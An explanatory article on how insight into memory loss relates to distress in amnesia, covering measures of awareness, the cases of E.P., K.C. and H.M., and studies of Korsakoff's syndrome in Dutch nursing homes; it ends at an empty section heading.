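# Insight into memory loss and distress in amnesia

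## What insight into memory loss means and how it is measured

Amnesia is memory loss far beyond ordinary forgetting. It usually follows brain damage or disease, such as a brain infection, a lack of oxygen, a stroke, a tumour, a head injury, or the vitamin deficiency that can come with years of heavy drinking. People react to it differently. Some grieve over what they have lost, some are frightened but can't say why, and others are cheerful and insist that nothing is wrong. The obvious explanation is that amnesia distresses only the people who know they have it. Testing this requires defining what it means to know about one's own amnesia, and measuring both that knowledge and the distress.

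Neurologists distinguish two forms of amnesia. Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new memories after damage or illness begins. A person with a severe case can talk with a visitor and have no memory of the visit a few minutes after the visitor leaves. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories formed before the onset, and it can reach back weeks or decades. Many patients have some of each. McGlynn and Schacter (1989) noted in their review of the clinical literature, *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*, that patients' intelligence, language and perception are typically normal or close to it. Unawareness of amnesia is therefore puzzling, because a person who still reasons well meets evidence of the problem all day.

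The same question arises for an emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think and feel as that person does. Its operators could roll it back to an earlier saved state, which would remove all traces of what it had experienced since then.

### Four kinds of insight

Insight into memory loss, which many researchers call "awareness," is a person's realistic knowledge of that loss. The definition covers at least four things, and a patient can have one without the others.

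Momentary noticing is realizing, in the moment, that a memory won't come or that something doesn't fit. For example, a man whose wife mentions yesterday's lunch tries to remember it, can't, and looks startled. Ten minutes later he may have forgotten being startled. Standing knowledge is a lasting belief that one has a memory disorder, which a person can recall whenever the subject comes up, without a new memory failure to prompt it.

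People with Alzheimer's disease can recognise memory failures as they happen yet lack general knowledge of their memory problems. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) describes an experiment in which patients judged their performance on a memory test more accurately after taking it than before, but an hour later their judgements were as poor as at the start. Lenzoni and colleagues suggest that people keep a long-term store of facts about themselves, including how good their memory is, and that the disease stops patients from updating it, so they continue to describe themselves as they were before they fell ill. After traumatic brain injury, the pattern is often reversed. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, reports fairly well preserved general knowledge of deficits but marked trouble recognising problems as they happen. *Insight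 and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (2026) reports no significant correlation between the ability to catch one's own errors and more general self-knowledge.

Rehabilitation researchers often use a model by the psychologist Bruce Crosson, which *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale* (2020) describes as a pyramid. The base is intellectual awareness, which means understanding that a function is impaired. The middle level is emergent awareness, or recognising a problem when it happens, and the top is anticipatory awareness, or foreseeing that the deficit will cause a problem. Intellectual awareness is close to standing knowledge, while emergent awareness is close to momentary noticing. This ordering is less convincing for amnesia, since the patients in the Alzheimer's experiment seem to have recognised their failures without retaining any general understanding of them.

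A person can also know that their memory has failed but be wrong about which period is missing. For example, a woman who has lost the last ten years may accept a doctor's word that she has amnesia and still expect her teenage son to be a small child, because she cannot tell where the gap begins. Something similar happens in Korsakoff's syndrome, an amnesia that usually follows long heavy drinking. McGlynn and Schacter cite a large study in which patients sometimes admitted, when asked directly, that their memory was poor, but often had no idea that it had changed recently. One patient whom Sergei Korsakoff described in 1889 was surprised to have forgotten meeting his examiner moments earlier, but did not see his poor memory as a loss, explaining that it had always been bad and did not worry him.

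The last kind of insight is understanding what the loss means for one's life, such as no longer being able to live alone, hold a job or follow a grandchild growing up. *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability* (2025) counts both this understanding and the bare knowledge that something is impaired as intellectual awareness. A patient known as R shows why it helps to keep the two separate. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, examined him about three decades after a herpes infection had destroyed large parts of his frontal and temporal lobes and left him with profound anterograde amnesia. Asked what it was like to be him, R replied that he was a "normal person with a bad memory". But he never rated his memory problems as extremely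 severe, and of the eight questionnaire items on which his ratings differed most from his clinicians', five concerned memory.

### Unawareness, unconcern and denial

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced two terms in 1914 for patients with paralysis on one side of the body. Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit as a result of brain damage or disease; Babinski's patients did not know they were paralysed. Anosodiaphoria is acknowledging a deficit without concern about it.

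R has both conditions, for different deficits. Philippi and colleagues classify his attitude to his memory as anosodiaphoria, while his attitude to his sense of smell, which the infection also destroyed, is anosognosia. Blindfolded, he could not smell a lemon. With the blindfold off, he said that he could, and when the examiner asked why he had failed before, he guessed that "sight makes things easier". However, Philippi and colleagues use anosodiaphoria to cover a lack of concern *or* of understanding, and R's low ratings are better evidence that he underestimates his memory problem than that he appreciates it fully and doesn't mind. The difference matters because a patient who underestimates his amnesia might be upset if he understood it, so his calm is much weaker evidence against the view that knowledge causes distress than the calm of a patient who does understand. *The dual-path hypothesis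 for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (2023) mentions a proposal that the two conditions lie on a continuum from lack of concern to complete unawareness.

McGlynn and Schacter use the term "psychological denial" only for a motivated reaction by someone who is in some sense aware of a deficit but unwilling to face it. Denial presupposes that the knowledge would hurt, whereas a person with anosognosia lacks that knowledge. Both people may say "my memory is fine", and no simple test separates them. Selective unawareness is one clue that can suggest anosognosia rather than denial. McGlynn and Schacter retell a 1937 case of a 76-year-old woman who was well aware of her severe memory impairment and her paralysed left arm but denied that her left leg was paralysed. A general wish not to be ill would probably have led her to deny the other impairments too.

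People can also overestimate their memory loss. In functional cognitive disorder, patients complain of failing memory although it is largely intact on testing. Larner (2021), in *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)*, calls this the mirror image of unawareness in Alzheimer's disease and notes that these patients can often describe in detail the lapses they report. Low mood is common among them. People can evidently believe they have memory loss and be distressed when they have little or no actual loss, although this alone doesn't show whether the belief or the low mood came first.

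### Measuring awareness

Researchers measure awareness in three main ways. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* (Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on which is the most accurate.

The quickest way to measure insight is a clinician's rating. A doctor or psychologist interviews the patient, usually hears from a relative too, and then rates the patient's insight on a scale or judges it present or absent. In *Anosognosia and avoidant coping do not impact work in early Huntington's disease* (2025), a physician and a neuropsychologist each judged whether a patient had anosognosia, and recorded none if they had any doubt. This rule avoids false positives, but it leaves partial unawareness out of the data. Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's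 Disease*, point out that researchers don't always know how reliable such interviews are.

The number of patients who seem unaware of their memory loss can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Moore, Lund and Russell (2026), in *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment*, reviewed eleven studies of people whose memory or thinking had declined without disrupting daily life. No two studies measured awareness in the same way. One team asked patients whether their memory had become worse, and 4.6% denied any decline. Another asked whether they had more problems with memory than most people, and 58.2% said no. An elderly person whose friends are also forgetful could answer no to the second question while knowing that their own memory had declined. The samples also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone.

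A discrepancy score is the difference between the patient's and an informant's totals on the same questionnaire about the patient. The informant is usually a spouse or adult child, and the two fill in the questionnaire separately. A common instrument is the Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia. Tondelli, Ballotta and colleagues (2024) explain its scoring in *Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*. Each of the 30 questions about difficulties is scored from 0 (never) to 3 (always), so each person's total lies between 0 and 90. The researcher subtracts the patient's total from the informant's, so a positive score means that the informant sees more impairment than the patient does. The numbers in this table are invented.

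| Invented case | Informant's rating | Patient's rating | Discrepancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| Ben | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Anna, rated by a less worried informant | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Carl | 6 | 21 | −15 |

Anna's score is 21 − 6 = 15. Tondelli and colleagues classed anyone scoring 14 or above as unaware, which would include Anna. Earlier researchers used wider bands, with 14 or less as aware, 15 to 31 as borderline and above 32 as unaware, and would have classed her as borderline. Ben also scores 15, although he reports many difficulties and Anna reports hardly any. With a different informant, Anna's score would drop to 10 and she would be classed as aware, even though what she knows would be the same.

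Carl rates himself as worse than his informant does. This is not rare, as nine of the 60 patients in the study by Tondelli and colleagues scored below −14. Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum*, attribute such over-reporting in people with normal test results mainly to emotional factors, and low mood can lower a discrepancy score in the same way. The direction of scoring also varies between instruments. *Additive effect of patient anosognosia and theory of mind deficit* (2026) describes the Patient Competency Rating Scale, on which high ratings mean good ability, so an unaware patient rates himself higher than his informant does.

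The method assumes that the informant is right. Cacciamani and colleagues warn that anxiety, depression, personality and the burden of caring can bias an informant's answers. But Moore and colleagues note that informants' reports often correlate with patients' test results, while patients' own reports do not, so the assumption is imperfect but has some evidence behind it. A deeper limit, noted in *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury* (2022), is that a questionnaire measures what people believe about themselves when they reflect, away from any task. Someone who notices every memory failure as it happens but then forgets it would look unaware. Severe amnesia makes this worse, because people have to remember forgetting things in order to report how often they do it.

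Tests of metamemory avoid the informant altogether. Metamemory is a person's knowledge of their own memory, together with the monitoring of whether it is working. The researcher asks how many items the patient expects to remember, or thinks they have remembered, and compares the estimate with the result. Cacciamani and colleagues give one formula:

(estimated score − actual score) ÷ maximum possible score × 100

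Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Anna expects to recall 10 words from a list of 15 and recalls 4. Her score is (10 − 4) ÷ 15 × 100 = 40, a large overestimate. But few people have experience of learning word lists, so a healthy person might also guess badly. Even a score of zero, which means a perfectly accurate prediction, would not show that Anna knows she has a disorder, because she might think that everyone finds the list hard.

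Researchers can also test how well people judge individual answers. This is called item-level monitoring, and it means being more confident in correct memories than in wrong ones. Researchers measure it with confidence ratings or with feeling-of-knowing tests, in which people predict whether they will recognise an answer they can't recall. People who do well at one level may still do poorly at the other. For example, Lenzoni and colleagues cite a study in which people with Alzheimer's disease predicted their overall performance accurately but were poor at judging individual answers.

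None of these methods reliably shows whether a patient knows which years are missing or how the amnesia will affect the rest of their life. Structured interviews come closest because the interviewer can ask directly about the practical consequences of a deficit. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* reports that these interviews predict rehabilitation outcomes better than discrepancy scores do.

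### Measuring distress

Researchers can ask patients how they feel, ask people who know them, or watch. Each approach has a particular weakness in amnesia.

Self-report is the most direct evidence of a feeling, but depression questionnaires typically ask about the past week or two, which a patient with severe anterograde amnesia can't remember. Patients may also fail to recognise their own low mood, which Gallingani and colleagues call affective anosognosia. They describe a study of 47 people with Alzheimer's disease in which informants reported more depression in the less aware patients, but the patients' own reports of depression were unrelated to their awareness.

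The question about having more memory problems than most people, to which 58.2% of one sample answered no, comes from the Geriatric Depression Scale. Answering yes adds a point to the depression score, so a patient who knows about her amnesia scores slightly higher for depression just by answering correctly.

Informants can cover the weeks a patient has forgotten, but they have to infer feelings from behaviour, and their own strain may affect what they see. If a worried daughter supplies both the awareness score and the depression score, her worry alone can make the two rise together. Direct observation of crying, pacing, facial expression or repeated anxious questions does not depend on the patient's memory and can detect distress that lasts only minutes. But brain damage sometimes causes laughing or crying without the matching feeling, and an observer can mistake a blank face for calm.

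That last error is one reason to distinguish between emotional states. Depression is persistent low mood or loss of pleasure, and anxiety is fear or worry about what may happen. Apathy is a loss of motivation and emotional response, and it can resemble calm. Quality of life is a broader judgement of how well someone's life is going, including their health, relationships and activities. In the dementia studies that Gallingani and colleagues reviewed, the most common finding was that unaware patients had less depression and more apathy. They also tended to have higher total scores for psychiatric symptoms. Unawareness would therefore seem to go with a better emotional state if researchers looked only at depression, but a worse one if they looked only at the totals. One study of 88 people with Alzheimer's disease linked awareness to anxiety but not to depression.

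### How insight and distress might be connected

If patients who are aware of their memory loss are more distressed than those who aren't, the simplest explanation is that insight causes distress, because learning what has happened to them upsets people. In that case, distress should begin or deepen when a patient finds out, and a patient who has never found out should at least be spared that source of distress. The kind of insight also matters. Noticing a gap in memory may cause a minute of alarm, while understanding that one will never be able to remember a new friend could cause lasting grief.

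Mood may instead change insight. Gallingani and colleagues describe the hypothesis that depressed people are pessimistic about their abilities and so report more deficits. If so, a depressed patient with a failing memory seems insightful partly because their pessimism happens to be accurate. Treating the depression should then raise the patient's opinion of their memory, even if their memory stays the same.

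A third possibility is that one lesion removes both insight and distress. Gallingani and colleagues suggest that damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that helps detect errors, could cause both unawareness and apathy. Such a patient would be calm about the amnesia because of apathy, not because they were unaware of it. One check is how the patient reacts to other bad news, such as a death in the family. If that also leaves them unmoved, telling them about the amnesia would probably change little.

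Distress can also arise without insight into the memory loss. A patient may be frightened by unfamiliar surroundings, or still feel upset after forgetting the cause. The patient may also sense that something is badly wrong without knowing that the problem is memory. A single clear case would show that a person can suffer without knowing they have amnesia.

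## Patients E.P., K.C. and H.M.: calm in profound amnesia

E.P., K.C. and H.M. are among the most closely studied patients in memory research. People who knew the three men describe them all as calm. Their cases seem to support the idea that amnesia distresses only people who know they have it, but the men lacked insight to different degrees. E.P. had no lasting idea that his memory had failed. K.C. could grasp facts about his case when someone pointed them out, and H.M. often sensed that something was missing. Each man also had brain damage that might have changed his emotions directly.

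### E.P.

E.P., a retired laboratory technician, developed viral encephalitis, an infection of the brain, in 1992 at age 70. On both sides of his brain, the virus destroyed the hippocampus, which is essential for forming lasting memories, and the amygdala, which contributes to fear and other emotions. According to UC San Diego's *Gone, But Not Forgotten*, his retrograde amnesia reached back 40 to 50 years, though he could still recall his childhood on a California farm. The neuroscientist Larry Squire, whose group studied him for 14 years, from 1994 until his death, said that his ability to learn anything new was "absolutely zero".

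A patient can learn that he has amnesia only after the damage occurs. If he can't learn new facts, he can't gain lasting knowledge of his amnesia, however often people tell him. E.P. behaved as this would predict. Foer (2025), in *He remembers nothing. She remembers everything*, describes visiting him at home with Squire about 15 years after the infection. When Foer asked about his medical alert bracelet, E.P. turned his wrist over and read it. "Hmm. It says memory loss," he said. When asked his age, he guessed 59 or 60, though he was in his mid-eighties. He added that his memory was "pretty good", although people sometimes asked him things he didn't know. He noticed individual failures but took them for ordinary slips.

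Squire remembered E.P. as always agreeable and pleasant, with a sense of humour, and a paper from Squire's group in 2000 called him affable. E.P.'s daughter told Foer that he was happy all the time. But house prices in the newspaper shocked him whenever he saw them, and he was sceptical of the researchers at first, Squire recalled in Live Science's *Autopsy Shows Why Famous Patient Couldn't Remember*. Over the years he began to treat them as friends and would go straight to the testing table. Some of his ease with them was evidently learned, although he never consciously remembered them.

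E.P. stayed calm when he read on his bracelet that he had memory loss, which suggests that being briefly aware of the bare fact need not be upsetting. But reading two words is very different from understanding that he had lost decades of memories and would soon forget the conversation, so his calm does not show how he would have reacted if he had understood this.

### K.C.

K.C. (Kent Cochrane) had a motorcycle accident in October 1981, when he was 30. After he died at 62, Gao, Keith and colleagues examined his brain (*Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory*, 2020). His right hippocampus was 91% smaller than the average for healthy people of his age, and his left was 83% smaller. He had severe anterograde amnesia and also could not recall any event from his life before the accident. His knowledge of facts survived much better. When shown old family photographs,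 he could name the people he had known before 1981, but he remembered nothing about the occasions in the pictures.

Unlike E.P., K.C. could learn a limited number of new facts with a great deal of repetition, including some about himself, so he could in principle have learned that he had amnesia. There is only slight evidence that he did. Shayna Rosenbaum, a psychologist who worked with him, told NPR (2014) that she believed he understood the importance of his case "in the moment", when researchers drew his attention to what he had contributed. To understand this, he presumably had to accept that something about his memory was unusual. It is unclear whether he would have mentioned it unprompted the next day. It would be wrong to call him simply unaware, or to say that he fully understood his loss and didn't mind.

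K.C.'s temperament changed after the accident. He had been a carefree man who spent late nights in bars, travelled to Mardi Gras with friends and took risks that probably contributed to several earlier mishaps. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) describes him three decades later as polite, cooperative and friendly, but "somewhat tranquil and reserved". He rarely started a conversation. K.C. agreed with others that he used to be thrill-seeking and extroverted. On laboratory gambling tasks he was neither impulsive nor drawn to risk, which fits the change, although there were no results from before the accident.

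On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he mostly agreed with statements that took a positive view of the past or looked towards the future, and seldom with those that would have suggested he lived only in the present. This is striking because he could neither recall a past event nor imagine a future one in any detail. His answers gave no hint that he was bitter about his past, but agreeing with general statements doesn't show that he had reflected on what he lost in the accident.

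### H.M.

H.M., later identified as Henry Molaison, became amnesic in 1953, at age 27, after a surgeon removed much of the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. The operation took out large parts of the hippocampus and most of the amygdala. His convulsions fell from more than 50 a year to about one every two or three years. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes him 14 years after the operation. His IQ had been 118 when last tested, well above average, but he scored only 64 on a comparable memory scale. After six months in a job, he could not describe the work, the building or the route there. But he could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow where he had lived for eight years, so he had retained some constant features of his surroundings.

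Unlike E.P. and K.C., H.M. had partial insight into his memory loss. He often volunteered that his state was "like waking from a dream". He seemed at ease in company, but he worried that he had done something wrong and kept apologising for possible lapses of manners, such as forgetting the name of someone he had just met. On three nights of a hospital stay in 1966, he rang for the nurse and asked, with many apologies, where he was and how he had got there. He knew that he was in a hospital but couldn't reconstruct the day before.

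The apologies and questions are examples of momentary noticing. The remark about waking from a dream suggests something more lasting, since H.M. kept describing himself that way without a particular failure to prompt it. But he had no stable understanding of his situation. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, often told him how special he was. In *Who Was H.M.?*, an extract from her book in Popular Science, she recalled that he could take this in for a moment but not retain it.

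H.M. was not always calm. In 1966 he travelled to Boston for testing while his mother was in hospital for a minor operation. His father had taken him to see her that morning. H.M. didn't remember the visit, but throughout the journey he said he felt uneasy and wondered whether something was wrong with one of his parents. The researchers explained the situation repeatedly, without lasting effect. He was still uneasy on arrival, then gradually relaxed, and the next day he seemed to have no idea that anyone in his family had been ill. Milner and colleagues remark that his concern faded nearly as fast as his knowledge of its cause.

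After his father died in December 1967, H.M. was irritable for a time, and one evening he rushed out of the house, angry that some of his prized guns were missing. An uncle had claimed them as an inheritance, but H.M. could not understand why they were gone. He calmed down once the guns were back in his room, and Milner and colleagues write that he had since been "his usual even-tempered self". At other times he described feeling apprehensive, and nobody could find a reason.

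None of this clearly shows that H.M. grieved over his amnesia. He was worried about his parents on the journey and angry about his guns at home. His amnesia probably made both episodes worse, because he couldn't remember explanations that might have reassured him. Memory loss can apparently upset someone even when he isn't thinking about it. Getting his guns back calmed him, and better insight into his condition might not have helped.

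### Other explanations for the calm

H.M. was usually calm even though he had some awareness of his amnesia, so unawareness does not fully explain why these three men were calm. Davidson and colleagues describe a clearer case of calm with awareness in H.C., a 23-year-old woman who has had amnesia since infancy, probably because her brain was short of oxygen when she was a week old. She knows about her memory problem and treats it with humour and acceptance. However, she never had a normal memory to lose, so her case may not apply to people who become amnesic as adults.

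Even for E.P., who fits the reasoning best, unawareness and amygdala damage are both possible causes of calm. If the damage weakened his fear and sadness, he might have been just as cheerful had he been fully aware of his memory loss. Gao and colleagues report that he had difficulty detecting fear and sadness in faces, and they think his amygdala damage was the likely reason. Recognising fear in another person's face is different from feeling it, but the result makes it harder to assume that E.P.'s emotions were normal.

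H.M. had also lost most of his amygdala, and Gao and colleagues describe his emotional responses as blunted. He rarely mentioned hunger, even when a meal was late, and didn't report headaches or stomach aches, so he may have felt distress without mentioning it. He was still capable of distress, though, since he was plainly uneasy on the way to Boston and angry about his guns. Amygdala damage doesn't always flatten a personality, either. D.A., another amnesic patient in the study by Davidson and colleagues, had such damage from encephalitis but remained warm and gregarious, and used humour to compensate for his memory loss.

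Amygdala damage is a weaker explanation for K.C.'s calm. Brain scans during his life had suggested severe shrinkage on the left side, but the autopsy found the amygdala mostly preserved on both sides. It was 47% smaller than average on the left and 43% smaller on the right. Neither difference was statistically significant, though comparing one man with 22 varied controls could easily miss a real difference. The tissue looked largely intact under the microscope.

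For K.C., it is more plausible that damage elsewhere in the brain changed his temperament. He had a bruise about 20 millimetres long in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobe that helps people attach emotional value to outcomes, and a smaller one on the left. He also had much more extensive damage higher in the left frontal lobe. With so many injuries, nobody can say which one made him calm after he had been a thrill-seeker, and his habit of rarely starting a conversation may partly reflect apathy. But K.C. was less excitable in general, so his calm about his memory needs no special explanation. It is harder to judge whether E.P. or H.M. changed in this way, because the accounts of them contain no comparable description of their temperament before the damage.

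All three men also led protected lives. E.P. lived at home with his wife, took walks around the neighbourhood, listened to the radio and sometimes ate breakfast three times in a morning. His daughter guessed that he was happy because he had no stress in his life. K.C. had his parents' support, and four of his five close relationships were with immediate family. Such a life spares a person many of the problems amnesia can cause, such as missing appointments or getting lost in a strange town.

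The evidence for this explanation is strongest for H.M., because he was not always protected from disruption. He lived with his parents, and after his father's death he spent weekdays at a rehabilitation centre doing simple work, such as mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays. His recorded unease, confusion and anger mostly followed disruptions to his routine: his mother's operation, nights in an unfamiliar hospital, his father's death and the disappearance of his guns. His surroundings had changed at these times, but his insight probably hadn't changed much. No similar disruption is recorded for E.P. or K.C., so it is unclear how calm they would have been in harder circumstances.

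Selection may also explain why famous amnesic patients are so often calm. Squire's group visited E.P. about 200 times, K.C. was a main participant in more than 25 published studies, and researchers tested H.M. for about five decades. A patient who panicked when strangers arrived, or became furious at failing a memory test, would probably not have been studied for so long. If half of all unaware patients were calm and half were distressed, but only the calm ones tolerated years of testing, every unaware patient who became famous would be calm, even though unawareness did not prevent distress.

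This bias could have affected which of the three became well known, but it cannot explain why any of them felt calm. It probably matters most for E.P. and K.C., who became important through long cooperation with researchers. H.M.'s operation would have attracted attention whatever his mood, although the decades of testing depended on his willingness. The musician Clive Wearing became one of the best-known amnesic patients despite frequent distress, so the bias does not exclude every distressed patient. A fairer sample would include every amnesic patient seen at a hospital, even those who refuse to take part or are too upset to finish the tests.

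## Korsakoff's syndrome: unawareness, apathy and quality of life

Korsakoff's syndrome is common enough for researchers to study unawareness in hundreds of people with amnesia. It results from a severe shortage of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking and poor eating. The shortage first causes Wernicke encephalopathy, an acute illness with confusion, unsteady walking and abnormal eye movements. If doctors miss it or don't treat it adequately, it can cause lasting brain damage. Wijnia (2022), in *A Clinician’s View of Wernicke-Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes Korsakoff's syndrome as severe anterograde amnesia with less severe retrograde amnesia, often accompanied by difficulty planning and putting events in order.

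Patients may also confabulate, which means producing false memories without intending to deceive. A man who falsely remembers going to work this morning has little reason to suspect that his memory has failed. Many patients believe nothing is wrong with them. Others, like the man Korsakoff described in 1889, admit to a poor memory but don't see it as a loss.

### Awareness in Dutch care homes

Between 2014 and 2016, researchers collected data in twelve Dutch nursing homes that specialise in caring for people with Korsakoff's syndrome. Selection bias is a smaller problem here than with famous patients, who were studied partly because they were pleasant to test for years, but some bias remains. Nurses completed questionnaires about 281 residents, but only 215 of those residents completed their own. The other 66 had more severe psychiatric symptoms and, in the nurses' judgement, were less able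 to manage everyday tasks. Some residents had other alcohol-related brain disorders, which the researchers could not reliably distinguish from Korsakoff's syndrome.

Gerridzen, Joling and colleagues (2019), in *Awareness and its relationships with neuropsychiatric symptoms in people with Korsakoff syndrome*, measured awareness with the Patient Competency Rating Scale. Residents and nurses each rated the residents' abilities on 30 items, from 1 (cannot do it) to 5 (can do it with ease). The residents' totals averaged 125.7 out of 150 and the nurses' 86.4, a gap of 39.3 points. By the usual cut-offs, 71% of residents had moderately or severely impaired awareness. The largest gap was on taking care of finances, where residents rated themselves 4.25 on average and nurses rated them 1.46. Residents and nurses nearly agreed on how well residents could control crying.

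The scale covers much more than memory, with items on cooking, driving, accepting criticism and keeping from being depressed as well as on remembering appointments and names. A high score therefore means that a resident overestimates his abilities in general, and he could get one even if he knows his memory is bad.

### The network of symptoms

Fidder, Veenhuizen and colleagues (2023), in *Impaired Awareness in People with Severe Alcohol-Related Cognitive Deficits Including Korsakoff's Syndrome*, examined how awareness relates to other aspects of life in the same 215 residents. They analysed 20 variables, including apathy, depression, anxiety, cognition, daily skills, social participation, medication and length of stay. Residents rated how satisfied they were with their quality of life, and nurses rated apathy and the other psychiatric symptoms.

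For each pair of variables, Fidder and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after holding the other variables constant. With only three variables, such as unawareness (U), apathy (A) and depression (D), the partial correlation between unawareness and depression is:

(r<sub>UD</sub> − r<sub>UA</sub> × r<sub>AD</sub>) ÷ √[(1 − r<sub>UA</sub>²) × (1 − r<sub>AD</sub>²)]

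Each r is the ordinary correlation between two variables. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unawareness correlates 0.5 with apathy and 0.2 with depression, and that apathy correlates 0.4 with depression. The numerator is then 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. In this example, unaware residents are slightly more depressed than others, but only because they tend to be more apathetic. Among equally apathetic residents, unawareness and depression are uncorrelated.

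Fidder and colleagues analysed all 20 variables together as a network and discarded the weakest connections, which left 26 of a possible 190. Five of these involved awareness. Residents with poorer awareness rated their quality of life higher, had worse cognition, were more apathetic, took less part in social life and had lived in the home for a shorter time. The connection with quality of life was the strongest of the five. Apathy was the most central variable in the network, with seven connections.

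Awareness was not directly associated with depression or anxiety. The indirect path ran through apathy and social participation, and on this path more apathy was associated with more depression. This may partly reflect overlap between the ratings, because a loss of interest can look like either condition. Even so, the finding does not support the idea that apathetic residents are emotionally better off.

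A network like this can rule out some simple accounts, but it can't establish what causes what. In the invented example, unawareness might cause apathy, which causes depression. Depression might instead cause apathy, which stops people from examining themselves, or apathy might cause both unawareness and depression. All three accounts predict the same partial correlation of zero. Measuring everyone only once also leaves it unclear which problem came first.

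A missing connection doesn't prove that two things have no effect on each other, either. Unawareness might spare residents some grief but make them angry about their treatment, and these effects on mood could cancel out. The method can also create a connection where there is no influence. Suppose unawareness and depression each make residents less likely to join activities. Among residents who rarely join in, those who aren't depressed will more often be unaware, since something must be keeping them away. Holding participation constant would then make unawareness look protective against depression even if it had no effect.

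### Are unaware residents really happier?

The strongest link was between poor awareness and better self-rated quality of life. Fidder and colleagues report that a study of Huntington's disease using the same questionnaires found the same association. It could mean that unawareness protects people, but it could also reflect how residents answer questions, because they supply both the quality-of-life rating and half of the awareness score. A resident who tends to answer every question positively would appear both less aware and more satisfied.

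The nurses' ratings of mood avoid this problem. If unawareness protected residents from depression and anxiety, these symptoms should be most common in the group with the best awareness. They were not in Gerridzen and colleagues' figures for the three awareness groups.

| Impairment of awareness | Residents | Had symptoms of depression or anxiety | Mean apathy (0–3) | Mean agitation (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
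| None or mild | 62 | 26 (42%) | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Moderate | 80 | 47 (59%) | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Severe | 73 | 36 (49%) | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Residents with the best awareness had the fewest symptoms of depression or anxiety. (Gerridzen and colleagues write that such symptoms were less common in the moderately impaired group, but their own counts and severity scores indicate the opposite.) The differences were not statistically significant after adjustment for age, sex and education, so they are weak evidence that awareness helps, though they give no sign that it is harmful. After the researchers also adjusted for cognition and length of stay, only apathy still differed significantly, and only between the moderately impaired group and the most aware group.

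Gerridzen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that unawareness might protect people with Korsakoff's syndrome from depression by making them indifferent to their illness. This could be true of some residents, but the study's data don't show it.

### One cause for unawareness and calm

Some residents may instead be unaware and calm because the same brain damage removed both their insight and their capacity for distress. Gerridzen and colleagues point to damage in the frontal lobes and their connections with deeper structures, which could explain both unawareness and apathy.

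Apathy could also cause the unawareness. Fidder and colleagues suggest that apathetic people may have little urge to examine themselves. A 2025 review of dementia care homes, *Awareness of the condition in people living with dementia*, treats apathy as possibly protective because it may make people think less about their illness. If so, apathy rather than unawareness would protect them from distress.

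A common cause of unawareness and apathy can't easily explain every case. In the Dutch sample, 153 residents had moderately or severely impaired awareness, but nurses recorded apathy in only 98 on a single-question rating, so at least 55 had impaired awareness without recorded apathy. That number depends heavily on how apathy is measured. *Apathy in Korsakoff Syndrome* (2025) reports that 76% of 175 patients in Dutch long-term care were apathetic on one longer questionnaire and 82% on another. An earlier, smaller study by the psychologist Jos Egger and colleagues found more apathy in patients *with* insight, although it relied on clinical judgement to identify them.

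Patients on antipsychotics were more apathetic in the 2025 study but less apathetic in Fidder and colleagues' study, perhaps because doctors had less reason to prescribe these drugs to quiet residents. Sedation could make a person look both indifferent and unaware, but adjusting for psychiatric drugs barely changed the link Gerridzen and colleagues found between awareness and apathy.

It is also uncertain how much feeling apathy removes. Oey (2020), in *Unraveling Apathy in Korsakoff Syndrome Patients Receiving Long Term Care*, reports increased emotional blunting, especially in patients who also had disease of the brain's blood vessels. Fidder and colleagues take this blunting to mean that patients still have emotions but can't display them. A case in van Dorst, Roosenschoon and colleagues (2025), *The Development of a Program to Identify and Manage Apathy in Residents*, fits this reading.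 A man took his brother, who has Korsakoff's syndrome, out for coffee and saw no pleasure in his face. When he phoned that evening, his brother said he had loved the outing. Nurses could miss distress in the same way. Professional carers in the study agreed that restless thoughts and agitation are common in patients who appear apathetic.

Residents with Korsakoff's syndrome may be calm because they are unaware of their memory loss, or because the same brain damage causes both the unawareness and the calm. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing aware and unaware residents, with and without apathy. If unawareness protects people, unaware residents without apathy should be untroubled by their memory loss but upset by a bereavement or a cancelled visit. If damage to emotion explains the calm, aware residents with apathy should be just as calm as unaware residents, and should also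 react weakly to other losses.

Changing what residents know would be a stronger test. Staff could explain the amnesia repeatedly, check days later what each resident had retained, and observe their mood throughout. If only those who retained the explanation became distressed, that would suggest ignorance had protected them. If residents came to describe their condition accurately but stayed indifferent to it and to other bad news, that would support the common-cause explanation. The experiment could hurt people, and Fidder and colleagues doubt whether it is desirable to reduce unawareness in residents who seem to experience a better life with it.

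### Change over time

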